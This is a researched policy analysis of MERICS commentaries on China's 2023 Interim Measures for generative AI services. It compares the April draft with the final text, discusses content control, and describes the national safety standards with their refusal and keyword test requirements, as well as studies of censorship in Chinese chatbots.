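# MERICS on China's 2023 Rules for Generative AI

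## MERICS, the Chinese regulator and the two versions of the rules

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are China's rules for chatbots, image generators and similar services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April 2023 (the April draft). The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, which was much milder, on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act at the time and the United States had no comparable federal law, so the Chinese rules drew considerable attention abroad.

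Analysts at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin, published three short commentaries on the rules during 2023. They treated the rules largely as a tool of content control, in which the state directs what people see by removing some information and promoting other information. After the final text appeared, they added that the CAC had given way to industry because its strict draft conflicted with China's ambitions in an international technology race. Both versions are public, so anyone can check whether the rules softened, but it is harder to establish why they did.

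### What the rules regulate

ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals run on large language models. MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI*, the last of the three commentaries, defines these as algorithms that produce text close to human language. A developer builds one by running a program over an enormous collection of text, the training data, and adjusting billions of internal numbers until the program predicts the next word fragment well. Engineers call this stage pre-training. They then train the model further on a smaller set of selected material, often with people writing or grading sample answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids certain subjects. English translations of the Chinese rules call this stage "optimization training".

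A finished model generates each reply afresh, so the same question can produce different answers. This is awkward for a regulator used to websites and social media, where a platform can delete a post and its moderators can keep a list of banned words. The company behind a chatbot can filter questions and answers too, but it cannot read in advance everything the model might produce. That helps explain why both versions of the rules cover the training data as well as the output, even though no company can check billions of training sentences by hand.

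Most duties under the rules fall on the provider. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English version of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer generative AI services. This includes firms that sell access to a model through a programming interface, even if they don't run a chatbot of their own. Certain providers must pass a security assessment with the regulator before they launch. Providers must also uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism, the rule of law and friendliness.

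### The CAC and its earlier rules

The CAC polices online content and writes many of the rules that internet companies must follow. MERICS's analysts say its mandate makes it "primarily interested" in limiting the influence of products like ChatGPT on public opinion. The agency had already led work on two sets of rules on algorithms before it turned to generative AI. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces both sets to the Party's long-standing worries about online content.

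The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, require platforms to promote officially favoured content and give users the right to turn off personalised recommendations. The rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for media that AI creates or alters, took effect on 10 January 2023 and require providers to review prompts and outputs and to label the results.

Much of what the Interim Measures require comes from these two earlier regulations. Article 12 requires providers to label images and video according to the deep synthesis rules. Article 17 requires some providers to file with the algorithm registry, which the recommendation rules created to collect basic information from companies about how their algorithms work. The deep synthesis rules also covered machine-written text, so China had limited regulation of chatbots before it had a notable chatbot.

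Sheehan also disputes the common view that Chinese AI rules are edicts from the top. He reports that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies all helped shape the two earlier regulations, and that companies persuaded regulators to use the blander term "deep synthesis" instead of the ominous "deepfakes". Companies had therefore influenced the CAC's rules before 2023, though on a much smaller point than those at issue in the April draft.

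| Rules | CAC's draft | Final text signed | In force | Agencies signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 3 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 7 |

In all three cases the CAC issued the draft alone and other agencies joined it for the final version. The generative AI rules took the least time, three months from draft to signature, and had the most signatories. The Library of Congress, in *China* (2023), lists the six co-signers: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planner); the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. Neither the economic planner nor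 the science ministry had signed the earlier rules.

### From ChatGPT to the final text

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five days after the CAC and its partners had signed the deep synthesis rules. Chinese censors promptly banned it, as Rebecca Arcesati and Wendy Chang of MERICS recounted in the online magazine The Diplomat, and Chinese companies rushed to build substitutes. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023, but it was poorly received.

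The April draft, which had 21 articles, came out a few weeks later. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* for DigiChina, a Stanford University project. The public had until 10 May to comment. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, point out that companies and legal experts also commented publicly, which gives outsiders some idea of what the submissions contained.

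The agencies signed the final text on 10 July, which the Library of Congress gives as the date of issue. The CAC made it public on 13 July, the date given by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *China* (2023). The text has 24 articles in five chapters.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the Interim Measures as China's first "departmental rules" on generative AI. Ministries and agencies write departmental rules, which rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Those regulations in turn rank below the laws of the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee. Departmental rules bind companies, but they must comply with the higher laws and depend on them for much of their force. Authorities punish violations of the Interim Measures under existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data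 Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, as Article 21 provides. If those statutes don't cover a violation, the agencies can issue a warning or public criticism, order a correction and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

The word "interim" marks the rules as provisional, although the text sets no expiry date. The word first appeared in the final version in July. The Chinese title of the April draft, which Huang and colleagues reproduce, calls the document simply "measures", so the Library of Congress is mistaken in remarking that the final version "still" has "interim" in its title. The word may have been added because a broader law was planned. On 31 May, the State Council had put an Artificial Intelligence Law on its legislative plan for the year, which Morrison Foerster took as a sign of more rules to come.

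### The institute and its position

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in Berlin in November 2013. According to Stiftung Mercator's *Explaining China*, Germany had close economic and political ties with China but little research on the contemporary country. The institute was meant to fill that gap and help decision makers. MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023) says that by its tenth anniversary it had more than 40 employees and an office in Brussels. In SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), the directors of other European institutes called it the largest European think tank focused on China.

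The foundation is still the sole shareholder. It supplied 52.6 percent of the institute's funding in 2024, on a budget of just under 4 million euros, according to MERICS's *Governance* page. Much of the other money is public. The German government decided that year to contribute 500,000 euros annually, France and Japan support the institute through what it calls a strategic partnership, and the sponsors of individual projects include the European Commission and two British ministries. Fees from 56 member organisations, 24 of them in the private sector, came to about 240,000 euros, about 6 percent of the budget. MERICS says that it refuses money meant to steer its findings and keeps sole editorial control. It also advises the German parliament and government, and a senior official of the German foreign ministry sits on its advisory board. European policymakers are therefore an important part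 of its audience, and two of the three commentaries end with the question of what Europe or other democracies could learn from the Chinese rules.

On 22 March 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry sanctioned MERICS, three other institutions and ten individuals in Europe in reply to EU sanctions over human rights in Xinjiang. The ministry accused them of harming China's sovereignty and interests and of "maliciously spreading lies and disinformation", according to Mo's *10 individuals, 4 entities in EU sanctioned for spreading lies, disinformation* (2021) in the state-run *China Daily*. It barred the individuals and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted them and the institutions associated with them from doing business with China (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). MERICS (2021) regretted the decision and rejected the allegations. China lifted the measures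 against members and committees of the European Parliament in April 2025, but MERICS remained on the list, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). MERICS was therefore under sanctions when it published all three commentaries on the AI rules.

This affects their value as evidence in two ways, and the more obvious one, possible bias, probably matters less. MERICS is sanctioned and has several Western governments among its funders, but its writers don't seem set on condemning whatever Beijing does. Their language is sharp in places, and Arcesati and Chang call the Communist Party "obsessed with information control". Yet in the same article they tell lawmakers elsewhere that parts of the draft deserve their attention, and the August commentary concludes that the final rules do not seem likely to kill innovation.

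The more serious limit is the analysts' distance from the people involved. The commentaries draw on published rules, official speeches, company white papers and the public proposals of Chinese experts, and none cites an interview with anyone at the CAC or at a Chinese AI company. Even published material was becoming scarcer. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a MERICS report, describes how the government was sharing less and requiring commercial data providers to restrict access from abroad. This distance hardly affects the analysis of the rules' wording, since the CAC published both versions, but it matters a great deal for claims about what happened inside the Chinese government between May and July 2023, because the analysts were inferring motives from the outside.

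### The three commentaries

Arcesati and Chang published "China Is Blazing a Trail in Regulating Generative AI – on the CCP's Terms" in The Diplomat in April 2023, soon after the draft came out. They argued that China had moved ahead of the United States in regulating generative AI, largely to keep its censorship intact, but that some of its ideas were worth considering in democracies. Arcesati works on technology and digital policy at MERICS and in 2021 wrote a longer report on AI ethics and governance in China. Chang covers Chinese technology companies.

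Vincent Brussee, then a MERICS analyst focused on digital regulation and China's social credit system, wrote the next piece for China Observers in Central and Eastern Europe (CHOICE), a research platform. *How Xi Steers Algorithms for China’s Online Ecosystem* discusses amendments that Chinese scholars had proposed to the draft and leaves open whether the regulator would accept them, which places it between 11 April and 13 July 2023. Brussee argues that the Party wants algorithms to spread approved content as well as suppress forbidden content, and that generative AI would test this approach.

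"China's Censors Back Down on Generative AI" appeared in The Diplomat on 7 August 2023, a week before the rules took effect, and on MERICS's site two days later. It argued that the CAC had to soften its draft because a security-first approach conflicted with China's innovation and geopolitical goals. Arcesati and Brussee wrote it together, as The Diplomat's *generative AI* page confirms, but MERICS's publication list, *Digital China*, now names only Arcesati. That looks like a quirk of the website, since the list also omits Brussee from the 2024 report with von Carnap, and Brussee has since moved to Leiden University.

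MERICS files the August article under "Comment", separately from "Report", and lists it as a four-minute read. It is the only one of the three commentaries written when both versions of the rules were available, and it describes only two specific amendments. None of the three is, or is meant to be, a clause-by-clause analysis. They also don't commit the institute, because under its published principles the views in its publications are "solely those of the authors". "MERICS's reading" of the Interim Measures is shorthand for what Arcesati, Chang and Brussee wrote over about four months in 2023.

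## What was softened between April and July

The April draft and the Interim Measures differ on most of the points that companies had reason to worry about. The table compares ten of them, following Huang and colleagues' translation of the draft and the China Law Translate version of the final text in AGORA.

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public; exempts organisations that develop or use the technology but "have not provided" it to the public |
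| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): content "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4(5): "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Art. 7(4): "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Art. 7(4): "effective measures" to increase the same qualities |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: all services to the public, before launch | Art. 17: only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
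| Real-name checks | Art. 9: users must give "real identity information" | No such clause |
| User profiling | Art. 11: forbidden | Art. 11: not mentioned |
| Retraining after a bad output | Art. 15: "within three months" | Art. 14: still a remedy, but with no deadline |
| Fines | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no statute applies | Art. 21: none beyond those in existing statutes |
| Promotion of development | Art. 3: state support for basic AI technology | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: innovation, applications, shared computing power, public data |
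| Issuing agencies | 1 | 7 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) revised its draft quickly. It approved the text on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period ended, according to the decree at the head of its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), another English version of the final text. The other six agencies also approved the text before the signing on 10 July, but the decree doesn't show when they did so or who asked for which change.

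### The exemption for non-public uses

Arcesati and Brussee singled out two changes in their August article for MERICS. They thought the more important one was that the rules "now exempt any non-public-facing applications" from scrutiny, "including all research and development activities". Their examples of such applications were language models for medical diagnosis and for automating industrial processes.

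A new paragraph in Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore run a chatbot for its own staff without any duties under the Measures. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, called the paragraph a "significant self-limiting clause" on the day the text came out.

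It is less clear how much the paragraph changed, because the draft may already have covered only services offered to the public. In Huang and colleagues' translation, draft Article 2 applied to the research, development and use of generative AI products and, separately, to services for the public. In DigiChina's forum on the draft, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner, one of the translators, found this puzzling because all the later articles dealt with providers of products and services, which seemed to leave researchers out. Sun and Zeng blame the translation. They read the Chinese sentence as a single condition, so that the draft applied only to those who developed or used generative AI products and offered services to the public with them. Kawashima's Japanese discussion paper on regulation and innovation in Chinese AI policy, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*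 (2025), translates the sentence the same way.

The Chinese grammar favours this second reading. The words "to the public" were already in the draft, although Qiheng Chen called them "an important addition" in The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*. So the new paragraph made explicit what was probably already the rule. This was useful to companies that wanted certainty, but it was a smaller change than the MERICS article implies.

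Only research and development that never leads to a public service is safely exempt. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data in pre-training, and Article 8 covers the labelling of data during research and development. Both concern work that a company finishes before anyone outside can use the model. If a company trains a model in January and opens it to the public in June, the exemption seems to apply until June because the company has not yet provided a service. It then becomes a provider and has to answer for the data it used in January, which it can't easily replace. Any laboratory that plans a public launch would therefore be wise to follow the training rules from the start.

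It is less clear whether Article 2 exempts a company's work on its next model if the company already runs a public chatbot. Read literally, the article exempts organisations that "have not provided" services to the public, so this company would not qualify. The law firm Cooley (2023) applies the exemption to activities instead, and considers internal research and use exempt to the extent that they involve no public service. That reading seems more sensible, but the text is ambiguous.

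It also does not define "the public". Cooley warned that the term might include business customers. But Sun and Zeng's later comparison of the two texts, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, cites an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports exempting both internal use and the supply of the technology between organisations. On that view, a firm could sell diagnostic software to hospitals without coming under the rules, but would have to comply if it put the same model into an app for patients. MERICS's medical example would therefore apply to only some medical uses.

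Services exempt from the Interim Measures can still face scrutiny under other rules. Sun and Zeng note that the rules on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms apply whether the customer is a business, an individual or the public.

### The "sufficient measures" proposal

The other change MERICS reported, the weaker duty on training data, has a longer history. In his earlier article for CHOICE, Brussee objected to the draft's requirement that a chatbot's output be truthful. He argued that truth depends on context, since a novel is fiction but becomes "fake" when someone presents it as reality. He also reported that Chinese scholars wanted companies to take "sufficient measures" to guarantee accuracy instead of bearing full responsibility for it. He was unsure whether the regulators would agree, "given their focus on security above everything".

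Arcesati and Brussee wrote in the MERICS article that Chinese experts had called for major revisions to the clauses on accurate and true training data, and that these clauses now required only "sufficient measures" as a guarantee.

That phrase is not in the final text. Both English versions have "effective measures" in the article on output and the one on training data. The Chinese in both places is 采取有效措施, "take effective measures", as shown in Cai (2023), *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, a side-by-side comparison of the Chinese texts for the law firm Zhong Lun. MERICS probably carried the wording over from the scholars' proposal.

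The difference between "sufficient" and "effective" is slight, but "as a guarantee" is more misleading. The draft required providers to be able to guarantee the accuracy of their data, while the final version requires them only to take measures that increase it. A provider can comply even if its dataset still contains falsehoods, provided it makes a real effort to improve the data. The agencies softened the requirement more than MERICS reported, and apparently more than the scholars had asked.

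The two MERICS writers also took a proposal that Brussee had first reported in connection with output and applied it to training data. Article 7(4) sets the duty for training data, and Article 4(5) sets a separate one for output. Accurate training text does not stop a model from hallucinating, for example by inventing a court case, and further training and filtering may help a model answer well even if it was trained on unreliable web pages.

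The mix-up does little harm to MERICS's argument because the agencies softened both duties in the same way. *Regulating Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm Allen & Overy, treats the two together and interprets the new wording as acknowledging the technology's current limits. Sun and Zeng describe a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. That departed from normal practice by Brussee's own account, because he had told readers of CHOICE that Chinese regulators judge platforms "especially" by the outcome.

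The change also mattered commercially. In the DigiChina forum, Toner had predicted that the draft's data clause would make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep pace with foreign competitors. Kimball Chen, another contributor, pointed out that language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in way to tell whether it is true, so a strict accuracy rule would force companies to spend more on checking both data and answers.

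Later standards filled in some of the detail that Article 7 lacks, so developers now have far more instructions about data than its words "effective measures" suggest. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets security requirements for collecting, preprocessing and using pre-training data, and has a separate chapter on data for later training. Another national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated, describes procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. The translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

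### Changes that MERICS left out

The most important change that the August article omits is probably the narrower requirement for security assessments. The draft required one for every generative AI service offered to the public, while the final text requires one only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Seven Chinese scholars had proposed exactly this change, according to Sun and Zeng, so it is a better example of the authorities accepting expert advice than the "sufficient measures" proposal.

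Jia and Wang noticed that Article 17 also no longer says the assessment must come before launch, although it refers to other state provisions that may set the timing. It is hard to tell how many services were exempted from the requirement. A general chatbot can plausibly influence public opinion, while a tool that removes photo backgrounds probably can't. Sun and Zeng report that by 4 September 2023, eleven companies had completed their algorithm filings and received approval to serve the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether the rules had required all of them to file or some had done so voluntarily.

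The deletion of real-name checks may have changed less than it seems. Jia and Wang inferred that people could now use the services anonymously, but the draft had based the duty to check identities on the Cybersecurity Law, which remains in force. Kawashima cites Article 24 of that law and reports the view that it is unclear whether the deletion removed the obligation. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, also warn that some services may still have to verify identities. They suggest the clause was dropped because a company selling access to its model through a programming interface may be unable to check who the final users are.

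Users lost some protection when the rules on profiling were softened. The draft barred providers from building profiles of people from what they typed and, unless another law allowed it, from passing their inputs to others. The final text does not mention profiling and forbids only the illegal sharing of inputs. Duan and colleagues think this gives companies more room to use conversations to improve their models. The final text also added some protections by barring providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and requiring them to answer users' requests to see or copy what they hold. The draft already covered requests for correction and deletion, and the general law on personal information still applies.

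Under the April draft, a provider that learned of an output that broke the rules had three months to prevent the model from producing it again, by retraining or similar methods. Meeting this deadline would have been expensive. Qiheng Chen explained in The China Project that companies would have had to retrain outside their normal development cycles and keep correcting old models, a particular burden for open-source developers. The final text removes the deadline, and its Article 14 applies only to "illegal content". The draft's requirement applied to any content that broke the rules, which could have included ordinary factual mistakes because the draft required output to be true and accurate.

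The fines were a much smaller threat than suspension of the service. The maximum was 100,000 yuan, or US$13,824 according to Teng (2023), a news agency report. That would have been a small sum for a large internet company, and it applied only to violations that no statute covered. The agencies kept suspension as a penalty but dropped the draft's reference to permanent termination. They also narrowed the duty to prevent overreliance and addiction so that it covered only minors, rather than all users as in the draft.

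Although the final text is milder overall, some changes made the rules stricter. Providers must now report illegal content to the authorities, sign service agreements with registered users and build only on foundation models from lawful sources. During inspections, they must supply "necessary technical, data, and other supports", which Sun and Zeng take to include the actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft had asked for descriptions. Article 4 now applies to users as well as providers. Under the new Article 20, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking them.

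### How unusual the revision was

MERICS called the Interim Measures "among the most significantly amended regulations in the history of the CAC", but its article does not compare them with other regulations. Other observers agree that the revision was large. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* on a proposed AI law describes the rules as "significantly" revised, and Kawashima writes of a sudden turn towards innovation. Neither compares the revision with changes to other CAC regulations.

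Cai's comparison marks five of the 24 final articles as entirely new and the other 19 as altered, so no article of the draft was kept word for word. The count exaggerates the change because adding a starting date to the last article counts the same as rewriting a duty.

MERICS's statement is plausible but unproven. To justify it, someone would have to compare the published draft and final version of each regulation the CAC has issued since 2014, when it gained authority over online content. The comparison would count the duties that the regulator dropped, weakened, added or tightened, and ignore changes of style. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis would be the obvious place to start.

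### What stayed

The final rules kept much of the April draft's structure. Providers must still obtain training data lawfully, have a legal basis for using personal information, give clear instructions to the people who label data, prevent discrimination, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. They are also still responsible as producers of the content. Toner had wondered in the DigiChina forum whether companies that only sell access through a programming interface would remain liable for everything their customers did with the model. The final definition of a provider still includes these companies. The agencies replaced the draft's new, undefined term for a content producer with one from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, but Sun and Zeng think the extent of this responsibility is still unclear.

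Above all, the agencies kept the clause on political content. Article 4(1) requires services to uphold the core socialist values and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, along with violent and obscene material. The clause became narrower in some ways. It now refers to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit and no longer mentions content that might disturb the economic order. The draft's ban on "false information" became a ban on "fake and harmful information", which may spare harmless errors. But the agencies also broadened the clause by adding references to national security and to harming the nation's image.

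The agencies reduced the accuracy requirement to a duty to make an effort, but they did not do the same with this prohibition. In the Cyberspace Administration of China version, the instruction is still "do not generate", and the clause has no exception for a provider that took effective measures and failed.

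## The rules as content control

The revised rules kept the ban on political content, as readers of Brussee's article for CHOICE would have expected. Most of the article is about the thinking behind China's internet rules, with the April draft as the latest case. All three MERICS writers see the rules on generative AI as an extension of an older system for steering what people read and watch, and Brussee's article states this view most fully.

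### Information as a public good

Brussee begins with Xi Jinping's 2019 demand that "mainstream values" steer algorithms. He explains that Beijing treats information as a public good, so an algorithm that distributes it must put the public interest before the company's profits, and the Communist Party decides what the public interest is. Chinese officials share Western worries about filter bubbles, but they also worry that people who see only what they already like may stop hearing official messages, such as calls to have more children as the population declines.

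By 2019 the internet regulator had sorted online information into three classes. Illegal information includes sexually explicit material, "false information" and content that harms national security, and people who spread it can face criminal charges. Negative information is vulgar, sensational or contrary to "social mores". Ordinary users can usually post it without trouble, but platforms and professional creators can lose their licences if they fail to resist it. Positive information reflects well on the Party, shows off Chinese culture or teaches good taste, and platforms have to promote it. Brussee adds that the boundaries between the classes are far from absolute.

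His argument depends most on the positive class. Deleting a post doesn't let censors choose what people see instead. A recommendation algorithm can show them approved material, which is why the Party wants to direct algorithms as well as restrain them. A chatbot could go further and write the approved material itself.

Brussee compares the division of responsibility to a Russian nesting doll. An app store is responsible for the apps it distributes, each app for the content it hosts, and the moderator of a group chat for what members post there. If a platform's algorithm recommends a post that criticises Xi, the platform is liable along with the author. The state can therefore leave most of the policing to companies, which earn most of their money in China and have little leverage to refuse. Brussee thinks this is very effective but makes companies so cautious that they censor too much.

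### Why generative AI strains the system

On social media, users write the posts and the platform carries them. The April draft treated a chatbot's provider as the "producer" of its text, so the provider would have had an author's responsibility as well as a platform's. This would have applied even to prohibited text that a user had deliberately prompted the model to write.

Brussee's example of the novel shows why a provider would struggle to keep its output truthful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short story in which a bank in a Chinese city collapses. The story is harmless as fiction, but if the user posts the same text on social media as news, it becomes a false rumour that might disturb the "economic or social order", which the draft also protected. The provider cannot tell from the text how it will be used, and cannot see what happens after the user copies it.

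In his other example, harmless content becomes sensitive because circumstances change. Pictures of football fans celebrating are normally innocuous, but during the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, people in China saw crowds without masks while living under strict pandemic lockdowns, and the pictures added to their frustration. A social media platform can tell its moderators to remove such pictures the same afternoon. A model that had already been trained would still treat them as harmless, so its provider would have to retrain it or add a filter, and a filter simple enough to build in a day would probably also block innocent questions about football.

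The July revision eased the problem with the novel, because providers now only have to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It did little about the pictures of football crowds, which were accurate but politically objectionable.

Companies were already finding their own ways to cope when Brussee wrote. Some chatbots cited only domestic sources, while others restricted the questions people could ask. He expected the limits on sources to lower the quality of answers considerably.

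### The political alignment problem

Arcesati and Chang, writing in The Diplomat in April, focused more on why China had moved so early. They attributed this "in large part" to the Party's desire to maintain social and political stability by keeping its censorship intact. They thought officials would probably welcome language models in useful fields such as healthcare, but feared that the technology could mobilise public opinion and so endanger state security. As evidence, they cited the draft's requirement that content reflect core socialist values and not subvert state power.

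They also thought Beijing could move fast because nobody could challenge its restrictions, but companies and scholars challenged the draft within weeks and the regulator gave way on much of it. Their remark that Beijing might have to accept the risk of chatbots giving politically sensitive answers has held up better.

In the August article for MERICS, Arcesati and Brussee called the companies' side of this the "political alignment problem", meaning the technical task of ensuring that as little output as possible violates the Party's information controls. The term comes from AI research, where "alignment" means making a model behave as people intend, for example by refusing to help someone build a bomb.

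A developer can try to keep forbidden content out of a model's output at several stages, none of which is reliable by itself. It can remove the material from the training data, but a user can still raise the subject in a question. It can train the model to refuse or to give an approved answer, but the training may fail when someone rewords the request. It can also put a filter between the model and the user, but the filter will miss euphemisms and block some harmless text. A realistic goal is therefore to produce as little forbidden content as possible, although Article 4 forbids it entirely.

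Arcesati and Brussee expected companies to cope with the content controls. They recalled that President Bill Clinton had compared censoring the internet to nailing Jello to a wall, but that Chinese internet companies had then built a thriving digital economy while helping with the censorship.

### Aims other than censorship

The same article says "it would be a mistake to see censorship as the only driver". Regulators were also responding to scams, AI-written drug prescriptions, financial risk and digital addiction, and some rules protect minors or require special modes for elderly users. Arcesati and Chang had described one such scam in The Diplomat. In 2021 the Chinese authorities found that criminals had made videos of faces from online photos and used them to open online payment accounts. Several of these examples concern other regulations. The best evidence of wider aims in the Interim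 Measures themselves is the duties on discrimination, personal data, intellectual property and addiction among minors.

The Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan ranks the aims in a similar order in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), published on the day the agencies signed the final text. He calls information control and the resulting stability the "overriding" goal of the AI rules. He ranks dealing with AI's social, ethical and economic effects second, and creating conditions for China to lead the world in AI third. He regards global leadership in regulation as a small bonus.

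Sheehan differs from the MERICS writers on who put the other aims into the rules. Brussee describes many of the protections as paternalism by the authorities. In his study of the two earlier regulations, Sheehan credits many of the social and economic provisions to people outside the government. In 2020, for example, a magazine article drew on the work of Chinese sociologists to show how delivery apps' algorithms were endangering riders. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the rules on recommendation algorithms had provisions to protect workers, which information control does not explain. Sheehan also found no sign that Xi had directed the AI rules in detail, as he did with some other policies, though nobody would have written a rule that contradicted his stated wishes.

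Sheehan's explanation has firmer support on this point because he traced individual clauses to their origins and spoke to people involved in Chinese policy. But his detailed tracing covers the two earlier regulations, and only suggests that the Interim Measures came about the same way.

If censorship was not the rules' only aim, other countries might find parts of them worth borrowing. Arcesati and Chang suggested that lawmakers in Europe and elsewhere look at the draft's provisions on labelling, personal data, intellectual property and discrimination, though they doubted that China could enforce them all. Their list also included the guarantee of accurate training data, which the Chinese agencies dropped three months later. Writing in CHOICE, Brussee advised Europeans more broadly to decide which values algorithms should convey, as Xi had, but to choose values consistent with individual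 liberty, accountability and equality. His account of over-censorship is a reason to be careful with another feature of the Chinese system, providers' heavy liability for what their models produce.

### The tests a model has to pass

Article 4 of the Interim Measures does not specify how well a model must avoid forbidden content. China's cybersecurity standards committee filled this gap with a preliminary draft in October 2023, a technical document in February 2024 and a draft national standard that May, according to *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), an overview by CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translates these texts. In late 2023, Qi, a researcher on Chinese technology, was already treating the October draft as the supporting document of the Interim Measures. In *AI in Chains*, Qi wrote that content control remained a central aspect of the rules even after the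 July revision.

The current version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups. The eight risks in the first group, headed core socialist values, largely repeat Article 4(1), from subverting state power to spreading "false and harmful information". The other groups cover discrimination (nine risks), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (five), harm to other people's rights (seven), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (two).

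The main numerical requirements appear below. The pass marks for refusals come from a summary by the website Tech Jacks Solutions.

| Subject of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | Provider rejects it if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
| Test questions | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates |
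| Model's answers | At least 90% of a sample free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 in the bank; model refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 in the bank; model refuses no more than 5% of a sample of 300 |

The current standard requires at least 90 percent of a model's answers to be safe, so it allows for some failures, which the wording of Article 4 does not. It defines a model's output as the raw text before any further processing, so the threshold applies to the model alone. An article in The Diplomat (2025) joked that users who wanted to discuss Taiwan or Mao with a Chinese chatbot could wait for the 10 percent of unsafe answers that the rules apparently allowed, but the provider can still filter out those answers before the user sees them.

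The questions a model must answer fit Brussee's argument particularly well. They must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. To pass, a company therefore needs a model that will discuss the political system without harming the national image or undermining social stability, which the standard lists as risks. A chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese politics would fail. In practice this favours the official account, although the standard does not directly require providers to praise the Party. It explicitly requires them to promote content only in services for minors, which must actively display material that is good for minors' physical and mental health.

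Most of the 31 risks have little to do with protecting the Party. CSET describes the 2024 draft as focused mainly on content the Party finds objectionable, but its examples include hate speech, defamation and copyright infringement, which most European governments would also object to. The political risks carry more weight in the tests, however. The minimum is 200 keywords and 50 test questions for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, and 100 keywords and 50 questions for each type of discrimination. The remaining risks need 20 questions each, with no minimum number of keywords.

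The list of drafters supports Sheehan's view of how China makes AI policy. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped write the standard, which contains the censorship tests that their own models have to pass. The other drafters included universities, a research institute of the public security ministry, and Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar whom Sheehan had singled out in 2023 as notable in Chinese debates on AI.

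The standard is formally only recommended, but its drafters meant it to support the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. Providers of such services need the regulator's approval. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

The regulator also checks models after launch. It ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, and Pan and Xu quote its report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. According to the report, Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Content control therefore survived the softening of the rules, and by 2025 it was much more detailed than anything in the April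 2023 draft.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu, two American political scientists, tested whether the models behave accordingly. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They ran the tests in 2023 and 2025 and published the results in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2026.

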